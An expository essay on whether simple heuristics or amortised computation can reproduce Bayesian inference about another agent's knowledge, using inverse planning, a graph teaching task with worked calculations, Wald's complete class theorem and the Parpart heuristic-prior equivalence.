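# Can heuristics or amortised computation pass for Bayesian inference about another agent's knowledge?

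## Inferring what another agent knows: the Bayesian account

Theory of mind, or mentalising, is the capacity to attribute mental states such as knowledge, beliefs and goals to another agent, and to use them to predict or influence what that agent does. *Satisficing Mentalizing* (Pöppel and Kopp, 2019) gives the example of a woman walking towards the office kitchen with a mug in her hand. An onlooker concludes that she wants coffee and believes the kitchen has some. The onlooker can conclude this even while knowing that the coffee has just run out, because the woman's belief can be false.

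Many cognitive scientists describe this ability as Bayesian inference. On this account, the onlooker has a model of how minds produce actions and uses it to infer the state of mind that probably caused an action. Models built on this idea predict people's judgements well, sometimes very well. This success does not show how a given person, animal or computer program arrives at its judgements, because at least two processes that need less computation could give much the same answers. One is a heuristic, a simple decision rule that uses only part of the available information. The other is amortised inference, in which a system reuses past inferences, or a mapping learned from them, so that a new case needs little computation.

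Teaching is a natural place to look for differences between Bayesian inference and heuristics or amortised computation, because helping a learner seems to require some idea of what the learner lacks. Psychologists disagree about whether it does. *The cultural evolution of teaching* (Brandl, Mace and Heyes, 2023) describes developmental psychologists who hold that an activity counts as teaching only if it depends on theory of mind. *The Cognitive Foundations of Teaching* (Lomas, Psychogiou and colleagues, 2026) objects that such explanations confuse the function of teaching, which is to promote learning in others, with the means of achieving it. A comparatively simple heuristic might be enough to promote learning. Weighing the two positions requires a Bayesian account detailed enough to calculate with.

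### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis once some evidence has come in. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, write it for a hypothesis $h$ and observed data $d$:

$$P(h \mid d) = \frac{P(d \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h' \in H} P(d \mid h')\,P(h')}$$

$P(h)$ is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence. $P(d \mid h)$ is the likelihood, the probability of seeing this evidence if the hypothesis is true. $P(h \mid d)$ is the posterior. Dividing by the sum over every hypothesis under consideration (the set $H$) makes the posteriors add up to one. Authors often leave out the sum and write $\propto$, "proportional to", in place of the equals sign.

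Suppose an onlooker gives a probability of 1/2 to a colleague knowing a shortcut to the station. The colleague always takes the long road if she doesn't know the shortcut, and still takes it one evening in ten if she does. This evening she takes the long road. The posterior probability that she knows the shortcut is $(0.1 \times 0.5) / (0.1 \times 0.5 + 1 \times 0.5)$, which is 1/11, or about 9%. The graph teaching task below relies on the same kind of evidence, where a route someone did not take helps show what they know.

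### Inverse planning

The weak point in that example is that it gave no basis for the figure "one evening in ten". To infer a mental state from an action, an observer needs to know how probable the action would be given each possible mental state, and nobody has a table of these probabilities. Inverse planning derives them by assuming that the agent planned sensibly given its goals and beliefs.

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, explain the idea by comparison with vision. Computer graphics calculates an image from a scene, and vision has to work back from the image to the scene. Planning, likewise, goes from goals and beliefs to actions, and an observer has to go the other way. For the forward direction they use a Markov decision problem, a standard formal description of a situation: the states the world can be in, the actions open to the agent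 in each state, what those actions lead to, and what they cost. In their mazes every step costs the agent a little until it reaches its goal, so a sensible agent takes short paths. The agent is allowed some sloppiness. It picks each action with a probability proportional to $\exp(\beta \times \text{expected value})$, where a high $\beta$ means that it nearly always takes the best action and a low $\beta$ means that it often strays. This supplies the likelihood, and Bayes' rule does the rest:

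$$P(\text{Goal} \mid \text{Actions}, \text{Environment}) \propto P(\text{Actions} \mid \text{Goal}, \text{Environment})\,P(\text{Goal} \mid \text{Environment})$$

In the first experiment, 16 people watched a dot move through a simple maze towards one of three marked goals, A, B or C. The animation paused partway, and they rated how likely each goal was. In some mazes the wall in the middle had a gap, which an agent heading for B would have used. When the dot went around the wall instead, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B, even at a point where its latest moves fit both goals equally well.

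The inverse-planning model that fitted best, one that let the agent occasionally change its goal on the way, correlated with people's average ratings at 0.97. That looks decisive until one sees the score of the rival. Baker and colleagues also tried a heuristic that looks only at the agent's most recent move and guesses that it wants whatever it just moved towards, and this reached 0.96. On most trials the two made similar predictions, and the heuristic's clear failures all came from the mazes with a gap, at the moments when the last few steps were ambiguous and the earlier path was not. (The heuristic is in fact a special case of the Bayesian model, with the probability of a change of goal set to its maximum of 1.)

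A later experiment in the same paper asked people to predict an agent's future path from its past ones. The heuristic fell to 0.54, and so did the Bayesian model with changing goals. Only the model that could represent a stop along the way to a final goal succeeded, at 0.96. This suggests that a Bayesian model also needs the right hypotheses to choose among.

These 2009 models infer only goals, and they assume that the agent can see everything. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, dropped that assumption. In their main example, a student leaves his office to find lunch. He sees a Korean food truck nearby but walks past it and around a building, finds a Lebanese truck on the far side, and goes back to the Korean one. People who watch this conclude that he most wanted Mexican food and thought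 the Mexican truck was probably behind the building. No Mexican truck appears in the scene, so an observer who only looks for the object at the end of the path cannot reach that conclusion.

To reproduce the inference, the model has to treat beliefs and desires together. For a single action $A$, with $S$ the situation, $P$ what the agent perceives, $B_0$ and $B_1$ its beliefs before and after looking (together, $B$), and $D$ its desires, the rule becomes

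$$\Pr(B, D, P, S \mid A) \propto \Pr(A \mid B_1, D)\,\Pr(B_1 \mid P, B_0)\,\Pr(P \mid S)\,\Pr(B_0, D, S)$$

From right to left, the terms represent a prior over the agent's beliefs, its desires and the state of the world, then what the agent would see, how it would revise its beliefs in response, and what it would then do.

Over 73 such scenarios, the model's predictions correlated with people's judgements at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. A version that assumed the agent's beliefs were true could not predict the belief judgements (correlation −0.02), which is good evidence that people in this task distinguished the agent's beliefs from the facts. A third model left out mental states and mapped features of the agent's motion directly to ratings, using ten weights fitted to the data. It did much worse than the Bayesian model on desires (0.62) but as well on beliefs (0.77), so the belief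 judgements alone would have given no grounds for choosing between the two.

Even a perfect fit between the model and people's judgments would not show how people reach those judgments. Baker and colleagues present their model as a claim at what the vision scientist David Marr called the computational level, which specifies the problem a mind solves and the right answer, but not the steps the mind takes to get there. People might, for instance, make a rough guess about someone's beliefs, use it to infer desires, and then revise the beliefs, without ever holding all the combinations in mind at once. Pöppel and Kopp give a reason to expect shortcuts of this kind. The sum in the denominator of Bayes' rule runs over every possible mental state, so it soon becomes impractical to calculate for anything but a small problem.

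### The graph teaching task

In the experiments so far, people report what they infer, whereas in a teaching task they are asked to act on it. Harootonian, Griffiths and colleagues (2025), in *Mentalizing and heuristics as distinct cognitive strategies in human teaching*, introduced a teaching task in which the thing to infer is what another agent knows. They found that some people's choices fitted mentalising and others' fitted heuristics that take less computation. Niv Lab (2026) announced in July that *Nature Human Behaviour* had accepted the study. Harootonian, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?*, gave the same task to language models.

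The task uses a graph of points (nodes) joined by one-way connections (edges), with one start node at the top and several end nodes at the bottom. Each node has a reward of zero or more. A learner begins at the top, moves straight or diagonally down until it reaches an end node, and collects the rewards along its path. It sees all the rewards but knows only some of the edges, and it takes the best path it can find using the edges it knows.

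The teacher sees the whole graph, all the rewards and the one path the learner took, but cannot directly see which edges the learner knows. The teacher then reveals a single edge, and the learner adds it to what it knew and plans again. The teacher's aim is to maximise the learner's expected reward on this second attempt. The teacher gets no feedback, and every trial brings a new learner, so the teacher cannot improve by watching which advice works.

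One example from the instructions has ten nodes and 17 edges. The learner knows nine of the edges and earns 4 points. Its last step leads to a node worth 1, although an edge it does not know runs from the same node to one worth 3. Revealing that edge would raise the learner's score to 6, while revealing an edge from there to a node worth 0 would leave the score at 4.

The graph task differs from the teaching problem that Shafto and colleagues studied. Their teacher knows a concept and picks the examples that will most raise the learner's belief in it, so has to anticipate what the learner will conclude. In the graph task, it is easy to work out how a new edge will affect a learner with known gaps, and the hard part is finding those gaps.

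Harootonian and colleagues call their ideal solution the Bayes Optimal Teacher. In slightly simplified notation, it gives each edge $x$ that the teacher might reveal a utility:

$$U(x) = \sum_{K \subseteq T} P(K \mid \zeta)\,\big[V(K \cup \{x\}) - V(K)\big]$$

Here $\zeta$ is the path that the teacher watched the learner take. $K$ is a set of edges that the learner might know, drawn from the full set $T$. $P(K \mid \zeta)$ is the posterior probability, computed by inverse planning, that the learner knows exactly those edges, given its path. $V(K)$ is the most reward a learner can collect from the start node using only the edges in $K$. $V(K \cup \{x\})$ is the same quantity once the learner also knows $x$.

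The difference in the square brackets is therefore the gain from revealing $x$ to a learner with that knowledge. The formula averages this gain over every state of knowledge the learner might have, weighting each by its probability. The ideal teacher reveals the edge with the highest average. The full sum is long even for the small graph in the instructions, whose 17 edges allow $2^{17}$, or 131,072, states of knowledge.

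### A small case

A smaller graph lets us do the whole calculation by hand. It has six nodes, with rewards in parentheses: the start S (0), A (1), B (0), C (1), D (3) and E (5). The edges are S-A, S-B, A-C, A-D and B-E. There are three complete paths: S-A-C is worth 2, S-A-D is worth 4 and S-B-E is worth 5.

The learner walks S-A-C and earns 2. Before watching, the teacher assumed that the learner knew each edge with probability 1/2, independently of the others. The five edges give $2^5 = 32$ possible states of knowledge, each with a prior of 1/32.

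The path narrows down which edges the learner could know. It must know S-A and A-C, because it walked along them. It cannot know A-D, because if it did, it would have gone from A to D and earned 4. It also cannot know both S-B and B-E, because it would then have gone to E and earned 5. It may still know one of them, because S-B without B-E leads to a dead end worth nothing, and without S-B the learner cannot reach B to use B-E.

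Three states of knowledge survive. Besides S-A and A-C, the learner knows neither S-B nor B-E, or only S-B, or only B-E. In each of them S-A-C is the best path available, so the learner takes it for certain and the likelihood is 1. In the other 29 states the likelihood is 0. Bayes' rule then gives each survivor a posterior of

$$\frac{1 \times \tfrac{1}{32}}{3 \times \tfrac{1}{32}} = \frac{1}{3}$$

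The path is also evidence about edges that the learner never went near. The probability that it lacks S-B has risen from 1/2 to 2/3, and so has the probability that it lacks B-E.

What remains is to work out the gain from each possible piece of advice. Revealing S-A or A-C gains nothing, because the learner knows them already. The other three edges give:

| Also known to the learner | Probability | Gain from A-D | Gain from S-B | Gain from B-E |
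|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither S-B nor B-E | 1/3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| S-B only | 1/3 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| B-E only | 1/3 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| **Expected gain** | | **2** | **1** | **1** |

Revealing A-D raises the learner's reward from 2 to 4 whatever else the learner knows. Revealing S-B or B-E raises it from 2 to 5, by completing the path with the highest reward in the graph, but only if the learner already knows the other edge, which has a probability of 1/3. The Bayes Optimal Teacher therefore reveals A-D.

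A teacher can reach the same choice with a weaker inference. Harootonian and colleagues define a Bayesian teacher that skips inverse planning. It treats as equally likely every state of knowledge in which the learner could have taken its path, even if a better path was available. In the small graph, these are the eight states that include S-A and A-C. A-D is worth 2 in three of them and nothing in the rest, for an average of 3/4. S-B and B-E average 1/2 each. A-D still has the highest average, though by a smaller margin, so choosing it does not even show that the teacher assumed the learner was choosing sensibly.

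### What the choice of A-D leaves open

A system that looks at this graph and this path and picks A-D may have done the calculation above. But it may instead have followed a rule, such as "among the unused edges that leave a node the learner visited, reveal the one that leads to the largest reward". The learner visited S and A, and left S-B and A-D unused. B is worth 0 and D is worth 3, so the rule picks A-D without estimating what the learner knows. Or the system may have learned, from many similar graphs, to map a path and rewards directly to an edge. Baker and colleagues suggested in 2017 that deep networks could speed up routine mental-state inference in roughly this way, by learning to produce fast approximate answers in a single pass.

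Harootonian and colleagues found that the Bayes Optimal Teacher best described how most of their language models chose, but they warn that a good fit does not guarantee humanlike inference about mental states. Heuristics agree with optimal teaching on many trials, and the paper cites Parpart, Jones and Love, who argued in 2018 that heuristics can amount to Bayesian inference under extreme priors. A language model could also have learned a sophisticated mapping that mimics the optimal choices "without explicitly representing learner knowledge". For this possibility, the paper cites work on amortisation by Gershman and Goodman in 2014 and by Dasgupta and colleagues in 2018.

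The question is whether we can ever tell from a system's choices alone if they came from Bayesian inference, heuristics or amortised computation, and what other evidence could tell us if not.

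## How a heuristic can equal Bayesian inference with an extreme prior

An observer can tell a Bayesian teacher from one who follows a simple rule only when the two would give different advice. On the small graph, both would reveal A-D, but changing a single reward would make their advice differ.

A teacher using the reward heuristic reveals the edge whose two end nodes have the largest total reward, regardless of what the learner did. Harootonian and colleagues compared this rule, among others, with the choices of human teachers. A teacher using the path rule reveals the unused edge that would most improve the path the teacher saw the learner take, as if the learner knew only the edges it walked.

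If the reward at E is 3, 5 or 10 and everything else stays the same, including the prior of 1/2 for each edge, the same three states of knowledge remain possible. This is because E is always worth more than the 2 points the learner earned. Revealing A-D therefore still gains 2, and revealing either B-E or S-B has an expected gain of (E − 2)/3.

| Reward at E | Expected gain from A-D | Expected gain from B-E | Bayesian choice | Reward heuristic | Path rule |
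|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1/3 | A-D | A-D | A-D |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | A-D | B-E | A-D |
| 10 | 2 | 8/3 | B-E or S-B | B-E | A-D |

With E at 3, all three teachers make the same choice, so we can't infer from the choice how the teacher made it. With E at 5, the reward heuristic picks B-E and earns half of the best expected gain. With E at 10, the path rule goes wrong but still earns three quarters of the best expected gain. Across the three graphs, the path rule earns 90% of what the Bayesian teacher earns, and the reward heuristic earns 85%. An experimenter who measured only how much the learners improved would need many trials to tell these teachers apart.

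### Changing the prior

These verdicts all depend on the prior of 1/2. Suppose instead that the teacher thinks the learner knows each edge with probability $q$, independently of the others. After the path S-A-C, the probability that the learner knows S-B but not B-E is

$$\frac{q(1-q)}{(1-q)^2 + 2q(1-q)} = \frac{q}{1+q}$$

so revealing B-E is worth $(E-2)\,q/(1+q)$. This is more than the 2 points from A-D only if $q$ is greater than $2/(E-4)$ (and E is above 4). With E at 10, the threshold is 1/3. A teacher who thinks that learners know about a quarter of the edges should therefore reveal A-D, which is what the path rule recommends. The same choice that cost a quarter of the expected gain under one prior is exactly right under another.

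For any fixed reward at E, the value of B-E approaches zero as $q$ approaches 0, and the path rule becomes the Bayesian choice. This happens because the learner becomes less and less likely to know any edge beyond the ones it walked, so nearly all of the posterior ends up on the state in which it knows only those. But this is true only in the limit. If $q$ were exactly 0, the teacher would be certain that the learner knew no edges, and the path it just took would be impossible. With any $q$ above 0, the teacher will abandon A-D if the reward at E is big enough. The reward must be above 24 for a $q$ of 0.1, and above 204 for a $q$ of 0.01.

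The reward heuristic is harder to justify, because it requires a prior that treats the edges differently or links them. With E at 5, if the prior treats all the edges alike and independently, revealing B-E is worth at most 1.5, however high $q$ is. If the teacher instead thinks that the learner knows S-B with probability 0.9 and B-E with probability 0.5, revealing B-E is worth about 2.45, which is more than revealing A-D. A prior that links the two edges can also make B-E the better choice. If four learners in five know S-B, and nobody who knows it also knows B-E, revealing B-E is worth 2.4. In the extreme case, where learners always know S-B and never B-E, it is worth 3.

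### Wald's complete class theorem

In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald proved the general result behind this, now called the complete class theorem. Under certain conditions, every admissible decision rule is the Bayesian choice for some prior. A rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in at least one.

When the number of possible states is finite, the theorem requires that the likelihoods and payoffs are fixed, that the decision-maker can randomise between options, and that the set of achievable payoffs includes its boundary (which it does if there are finitely many options and observations). With infinitely many states, the theorem needs extra assumptions, or it has to include limits of Bayesian rules as well as the Bayesian rules themselves.

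The small graph has 32 states of knowledge and five edges to reveal, so it meets the theorem's finiteness conditions. If no other policy beats a teacher's advice in every state, the teacher will therefore look Bayesian to anyone free to choose the prior. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the prior is plausible, or show whether the teacher calculated anything.

Some heuristics can't match Bayesian inference under any prior. Imagine a graph that runs from the start through two nodes worth 3 each, then forks to end nodes worth 0 and 2. A learner walks to the end node worth 0. The reward heuristic reveals the edge between the two nodes worth 3, because that edge has the largest total, even though the learner has just walked along it. Whatever else the learner knows, this advice gains nothing, while revealing the edge to the node worth 2 always gains 2. No prior over the learner's knowledge therefore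 makes the heuristic's choice optimal. So the claim that a teacher "appears Bayesian" under some prior rules out some kinds of wasteful advice. For it to rule out much more, a researcher has to fix the prior before looking at the teacher's choices.

### Tallying and take-the-best

Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, proved such an equivalence for two of the best-known heuristics in psychology. Both apply to paired comparisons, such as predicting which of two football teams will win. The evidence in this example is a set of cues, namely league position, the last result between the teams, who plays at home, and who has scored more goals recently. Each cue favours one team or neither.

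Tallying counts the cues in favour of each team and picks the team with more. Take-the-best goes through the cues from most to least valid, stops at the first one that favours either team, and picks that team. A cue's validity is the share of past comparisons it got right, excluding those where it favoured neither team. If one team leads on the most valid cue and trails on the other three, take-the-best picks that team and tallying picks its opponent.

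The heuristics are usually compared with linear regression, a full-information method that gives each cue its own weight and adds up the weighted cues. Regression also accounts for overlap between cues. For example, a team high in the league has usually scored a lot of goals, so league position and goals scored provide some of the same information. Both heuristics ignore this overlap, and tallying also ignores differences in the cues' validity.

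To connect tallying with regression, Parpart and colleagues start from ridge regression, a standard method that penalises large weights. It chooses the weights $w$ that minimise

$$\|y - Xw\|^2 + \theta\,\|w\|^2$$

where $X$ holds the cues and $y$ the outcomes of past comparisons. The penalty has an exact Bayesian reading. It is equivalent to a normal prior on each weight, centred on zero with variance $\eta^2$, where $\theta = \sigma^2/\eta^2$ and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in the outcomes. A small $\eta$ means a strong prior that the weights are close to zero.

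Their half-ridge model adds one assumption, that the direction of every cue is known in advance. A higher league position may or may not help to predict a win, but it never predicts a loss. This cuts the bell curve of the prior in half at zero. Dividing the weights by $\eta$ makes no difference to which team wins a comparison, and it makes the posterior easier to follow. Before the cut at zero, the rescaled weights have a normal distribution with

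$$\text{mean } \eta\,(\eta^2 X^TX + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^Ty \qquad \text{and covariance } \sigma^2(\eta^2 X^TX + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}$$

As $\eta$ goes to 0, the mean goes to zero and the covariance goes to the identity matrix $I$. The past outcomes $y$ enter only through the mean, so they no longer have any effect. Each cue's weight then follows half of a standard bell curve, whose average is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.8. This average is the same for every cue, so the ratio of any two weights goes to one, and the model becomes tallying, which weights all cues equally and adds them up.

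The proof depends on knowing the directions. In ordinary ridge regression, a very strong prior also shrinks the weights towards zero, but their ratios still depend on how closely each cue went with the outcome in the data. The shape of the prior matters less. Parpart and colleagues found that lasso regression, which uses a more sharply peaked prior, also turns into tallying in the limit if the directions are known. So even if someone tallied perfectly, we could not tell from their behaviour which prior to attribute to them.

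Take-the-best needed a different model, the covariance model, and an extra component. The covariance model copies the outcome once for each cue and lets every cue predict every copy. The prior penalises only the cross-weights, which connect a cue to another cue's copy. With no penalty, every copy gets the ordinary regression weights. An infinitely strong penalty removes the cross-weights, and with them all information about the overlap between cues. Each cue then predicts only its own copy, and its weight depends only on its validity $v$. The weight is $2v - 1$, so a cue with a validity of 3/4 gets a weight of 1/2.

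Adding up these weights would give a weighted vote rather than take-the-best, so the model has a separate decision rule that follows the copy with the largest output in either direction. Cues that favour neither team have an output of zero, so this amounts to following the most valid cue that distinguishes the teams. Counting how many copies favour each team instead turns the same model into tallying.

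This makes the result for take-the-best weaker than the result for tallying. The prior alone produces tallying in the half-ridge model, whereas in the covariance model the prior makes the cues independent of each other and the decision rule makes the model rely on just one. Binz, Gershman and colleagues (2022) make the same observation in *Heuristics From Bounded Meta-Learned Inference*. Parpart and colleagues also acknowledge that copying the outcome makes the covariance model an artificial description of the problem.

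### Is less ever more?

The proofs show that heuristics and regression lie at opposite ends of a continuum of prior strength. Parpart and colleagues then tested where on the continuum predictions are best. They used 20 datasets that earlier researchers had used to show how well heuristics perform, on subjects from house prices to how long mammals sleep, with 3 to 18 cues each. They trained the models on 10, 20 or 115 comparisons, tested them on the rest, and repeated this for 1,000 random splits.

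An intermediate prior did best in all 20 datasets, for both models. The best prior must, by definition, do at least as well as either extreme, but the result is still informative because an extreme prior could have been the best.

The result bears on a well-known claim in *Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) that beyond a certain point, more information or computation makes predictions worse, even if it takes no extra effort. Gigerenzer and Brighton call this a less-is-more effect, and argue that people don't use heuristics merely to save effort at the expense of accuracy. Their main evidence comes from the same 20 datasets. On average, regression fitted the data it had already seen better than tallying or take-the-best, but both heuristics predicted new cases better. Take-the-best looked up only 2.4 cues per decision, against 7.7 for regression and tallying.

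Parpart and colleagues reproduced effects of this kind. With 10 or 20 training cases, tallying beat ordinary regression in 11 of the 20 datasets, and take-the-best beat it in 18. But they explain the result differently. Ordinary regression has in effect no prior, so it fits a small sample far too closely. In the house-price data, take-the-best predicted better than regression after 20 training cases but worse after 100. When the half-ridge model was given the directions of the cues, which removed one source of error, even the regression end of its range beat tallying.

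Losing to a heuristic shows that regression used the information badly, not that the information was better ignored. Parpart and colleagues seem to be right about what is optimal in principle. But their general argument assumes a correctly specified Bayesian model, and the best strength of the prior can differ from one domain to another. Someone who has to learn the right strength from only ten cases might still do well to tally.

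Whether people use such heuristics is a separate question. *Homo heuristicus Outnumbered* (2011), a comment on Gigerenzer and Brighton, disputes their claim that most individuals do. Binz and colleagues reviewed the experiments and found the evidence mixed. People seem more likely to use take-the-best when consulting a cue takes money, time or memory, but models that weigh several cues usually fit better when all the cues are visible.

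### Mimicry in both directions

The resemblance between heuristics and Bayesian inference is a problem for advocates of either. Gigerenzer and Brighton describe how a baseball outfielder can catch a high ball by fixing his gaze on it and adjusting his running speed to keep the angle of his gaze constant. This takes him to the right place as if he had solved differential equations for the ball's flight, but without any estimate of wind, spin or distance. A model that computes the trajectory would predict where he ends up but would be wrong about how he got there.

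Parpart and colleagues point out that the opposite mistake is also possible. A heuristic may fit people's choices only because it resembles the subtler strategy they actually use. If the brain has a practical way to use all the cues and give less weight to the less reliable information, its choices could be close enough to those of tallying or take-the-best for the heuristic to fit.

The small graph has the same problem. A teacher might do the full Bayesian calculation but think that learners know only one edge in twenty. This teacher would reveal A-D until the reward at E passes 44. If the rewards in an experiment stopped at 10, the path rule would predict all of this teacher's choices, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the teacher never considers what the learner might know beyond the path.

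### Can a Bayesian model fit anything?

If nearly any sensible behaviour is Bayesian under some prior, a researcher who picks the prior after seeing the data can almost always make a Bayesian model fit. Two critiques raise versions of this worry. Jones and Love (2011), in *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?*, object that much Bayesian research tries to explain behaviour from rational principles without reference to psychological or neurological processes. They compare this with behaviourism, which also set mechanisms aside. Bowers and Davis (2012), in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*, argue that modellers can adjust the priors, the likelihoods and the utilities (what the agent is supposed to want) in too many arbitrary ways after seeing the results.

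One example is an illusion in which objects seem to move more slowly when contrast is low, as in fog. A Bayesian model from 2002 explained it by a prior belief that things tend to move slowly, which counts for more when the view is poor. The modellers acknowledged that they had no direct evidence for this prior. Later experiments found that fast objects can seem faster at low contrast. Two advocates of the model replied that it could fit such results too, if the prior rose again at high speeds.

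Another example concerns utilities. Football goalkeepers save the most penalties when they wait to see where the ball goes, yet they nearly always dive early. One analysis concluded that diving early is optimal because goalkeepers also want to avoid the embarrassment of conceding a goal while standing still. Bowers and Davis find this psychologically plausible, but they object that if goalkeepers had waited, that would also have counted as optimal under the same approach, on the assumption that they only wanted to save penalties.

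Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012), in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, distinguish the Bayesian framework from the models built with it. Nobody can falsify the framework directly, but they say the same is true of evolutionary theory or the idea that the mind is a neural network. A framework survives if it keeps producing useful models. A specific Bayesian model, with its priors and likelihoods written down, makes predictions that can turn out to be wrong. They add that other kinds of model are just as adjustable, and that the only difference is that the assumptions of Bayesian models are explicit.

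They do accept that a claim of optimality needs a tighter constraint. As an example of good practice, they cite a 2006 study of everyday predictions in which Griffiths and Tenenbaum derived the model's priors from empirical estimates they had collected of the relevant quantities.

In their rejoinder, *Is That What Bayesians Believe?*, Bowers and Davis (2012) object that a successful fit is weak evidence for the particular priors and likelihoods in a Bayesian model, because another set would quite likely have done just as well. They say they never claimed that Bayesian models have more free parameters than their rivals.

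The small graph helps to show how far the charge holds. Suppose a teacher chooses between revealing A-D and revealing B-E in each of the three versions, where E is worth 3, 5 and 10. This gives eight possible patterns of choices. Assume that the learner always takes the best path it knows and that the teacher's prior is the same in all three versions. Let $\pi$ be the posterior probability that the learner knows S-B but not B-E. Revealing B-E is worth $\pi$, $3\pi$ and $8\pi$ respectively, while revealing A-D is always worth 2.

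No value of $\pi$ can justify B-E when the reward at E is 3, because $\pi$ can't exceed 1. And a teacher who chooses B-E at 5 must also choose it at 10. This leaves three patterns out of eight:

| Choices with E at 3, 5 and 10 | Values of $\pi$ that justify them | Also the pattern of |
|---|---|---|
| A-D, A-D, A-D | below 1/4 | the path rule |
| A-D, A-D, B-E | between 1/4 and 2/3 | the Bayesian teacher with a prior of 1/2 |
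| A-D, B-E, B-E | above 2/3 | the reward heuristic |

So even with a completely free prior, the Bayesian account would fail on five of the eight patterns. But the three it can fit include those of both heuristics it was supposed to compete with, so Bowers and Davis are right about this comparison. If the researcher may choose a new prior for each graph, the account rules out only the patterns with B-E at 3.

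Fixing the prior in advance would make it possible to distinguish the heuristic from Bayesian inference again. If the teacher believes that learners know half of the edges, only the middle pattern is Bayesian. But it is hard to establish what the teacher believes, since people who are told that the probability is 1/2 may not reason with it.

Even then, the middle pattern would not show that the teacher had worked through Bayes' rule. The two sides disagree less about this than their titles suggest. For Bowers and Davis, an algorithm counts as Bayesian only if it stores priors as probability distributions, estimates likelihoods from the incoming data, multiplies the two, and does the same for at least some of the alternative hypotheses. Griffiths and colleagues doubt that any of their fellow researchers attribute such an algorithm to the mind. They think an optimal solution explains why people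 behave as they do, much as aerodynamics explains flight without describing a bird's muscles. Bowers and Davis found this hard to reconcile with what Bayesian researchers had written elsewhere, including talk of pushing Bayesian models "down through the algorithmic and implementation levels".

### Where heuristics might come from

A match between a heuristic and some prior doesn't explain how people come to use that heuristic on the right problems. Binz and colleagues propose that people adapt to the kinds of problem they meet, within a limit on how complicated their method can be. Their model is a neural network trained on many paired-comparison tasks to infer the weights of the cues from a few examples. Training penalises the network's description length, roughly the number of bits needed to store its settings.

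What the network learned depended on the tasks. If the cues always came in order of importance, it learned to rely on the top cue alone, much like take-the-best. If every cue pointed in a known direction, it learned to weight them equally, which is essentially tallying. If it had neither kind of information, it learned to weigh the cues separately. Without the penalty, the network only leaned towards the heuristics, mostly when it had seen few examples. So in these simulations the network needed both a suitable environment and a limit on complexity to arrive at a heuristic.

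In a test of these predictions, students guessed which of two aliases would win a sports contest, using numerical attributes of each. They could freely see all the information they needed.

| What participants knew | Number of participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The ranking of four cues | 28 | The single-cue rule fitted 23 best |
| The directions of four cues | 24 | Equal weighting fitted all 24 best |
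| Neither, with two cues | 27 | The penalised network fitted 22 best |

The last experiment used only two cues because many participants had performed close to chance with four. For the first two experiments, the individual comparisons left out the paper's own network because its predictions overlapped so heavily with those of the heuristics. On the pooled data, the network fitted better than any other model.

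These results are clear, and they predict when each heuristic should appear, as critics of flexible models had asked. But they count against Bayesian inference less than they seem to, because the "ideal observer" that lost to equal weighting in the second experiment had a prior that allowed negative weights, although the participants knew that every cue pointed upwards. A Bayesian who used this information would have started from something like the half-ridge prior and been much closer to tallying from the beginning.

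Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *The ABC of heuristics*, connect heuristics to Bayesian inference through how people might carry out the inference, rather than through the prior. ABC stands for approximate Bayesian computation, which Turner and Van Zandt (2012), in *A tutorial on approximate Bayesian computation*, describe as a form of Bayesian inference that needs no explicit likelihood function. The reasoner simulates what each hypothesis would produce and keeps those whose results resemble the evidence, instead of calculating how probable the evidence is under each one. To make this manageable, the reasoner compares only a summary, such as a count. Valentin and colleagues argue that many heuristics work this way, with mental simulations or memories of past cases in place of a computer's samples.

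The test case is a 2023 experiment in which people watched components activate over time and had to work out the causal links between them. A model that compared simple counts of events matched people's judgements at least as well as the exact Bayesian model and earlier heuristic accounts did.

A teacher could treat the small graph in the same way, by imagining learners who know random sets of edges and keeping those who behave like the real one. The quality of the advice then depends on which summary of the learner's behaviour the teacher compares. If the teacher compares whole paths, the remaining learners have the three states of knowledge from the exact calculation, so the answer is the same. If the teacher compares only the first step, which was to A, nine states remain, and in six of them the learner already knows A-D. With E at 5, A-D is still the best advice, with an expected gain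 of 6/9 to 5/9. With E at 6, the expected gain from B-E rises to 8/9, so the teacher reveals B-E (or S-B, which does equally well), while the exact calculation still favours A-D by 2 to 4/3.

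## How amortised inference reproduces online inference

Online inference works out the posterior afresh for each case. A teacher who imagines random learners and keeps those who behave like the real one has to repeat the process for the next learner, and so does a teacher who does the exact calculation. Amortised inference avoids most of this repetition by reusing earlier work. The name comes from accounting, where a firm amortises the cost of a machine by spreading it over the years of use.

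### Stored answers, stored parts and recognition networks

The simplest way to reuse an inference is to remember the answer. *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning* (Gershman and Goodman, 2014) gives the example of a blotchy picture of a dalmatian that most people can't make out at first. Once they have found the dog, they see it immediately whenever they look again. A teacher could likewise remember to reveal A-D in response to the path S-A-C on the small graph. But this memory doesn't help if the graph changes. For example, if the reward at E rises from 5 to 10, A-D is no longer the best advice.

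A teacher who had stored a partial result would cope better. After the path S-A-C, the same three states of knowledge remain possible, each with a probability of 1/3, whether E is worth 5 or 10. A teacher who has kept this posterior only needs to recalculate the gains.

*Learning Stochastic Inverses* (Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman, 2013) describes a general method for storing parts of this kind. The method works with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how some variables influence others, with a probability attached to each influence. These probabilities run from causes to effects. The method uses samples to estimate local probabilities that run from effects to causes, then chains these "stochastic inverses" together to get quickly from an observation to a likely explanation. The estimates become exact only as the number of samples grows without limit. With finitely many samples, the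 method can treat the explanations as proposals, which a standard sampling method accepts or rejects.

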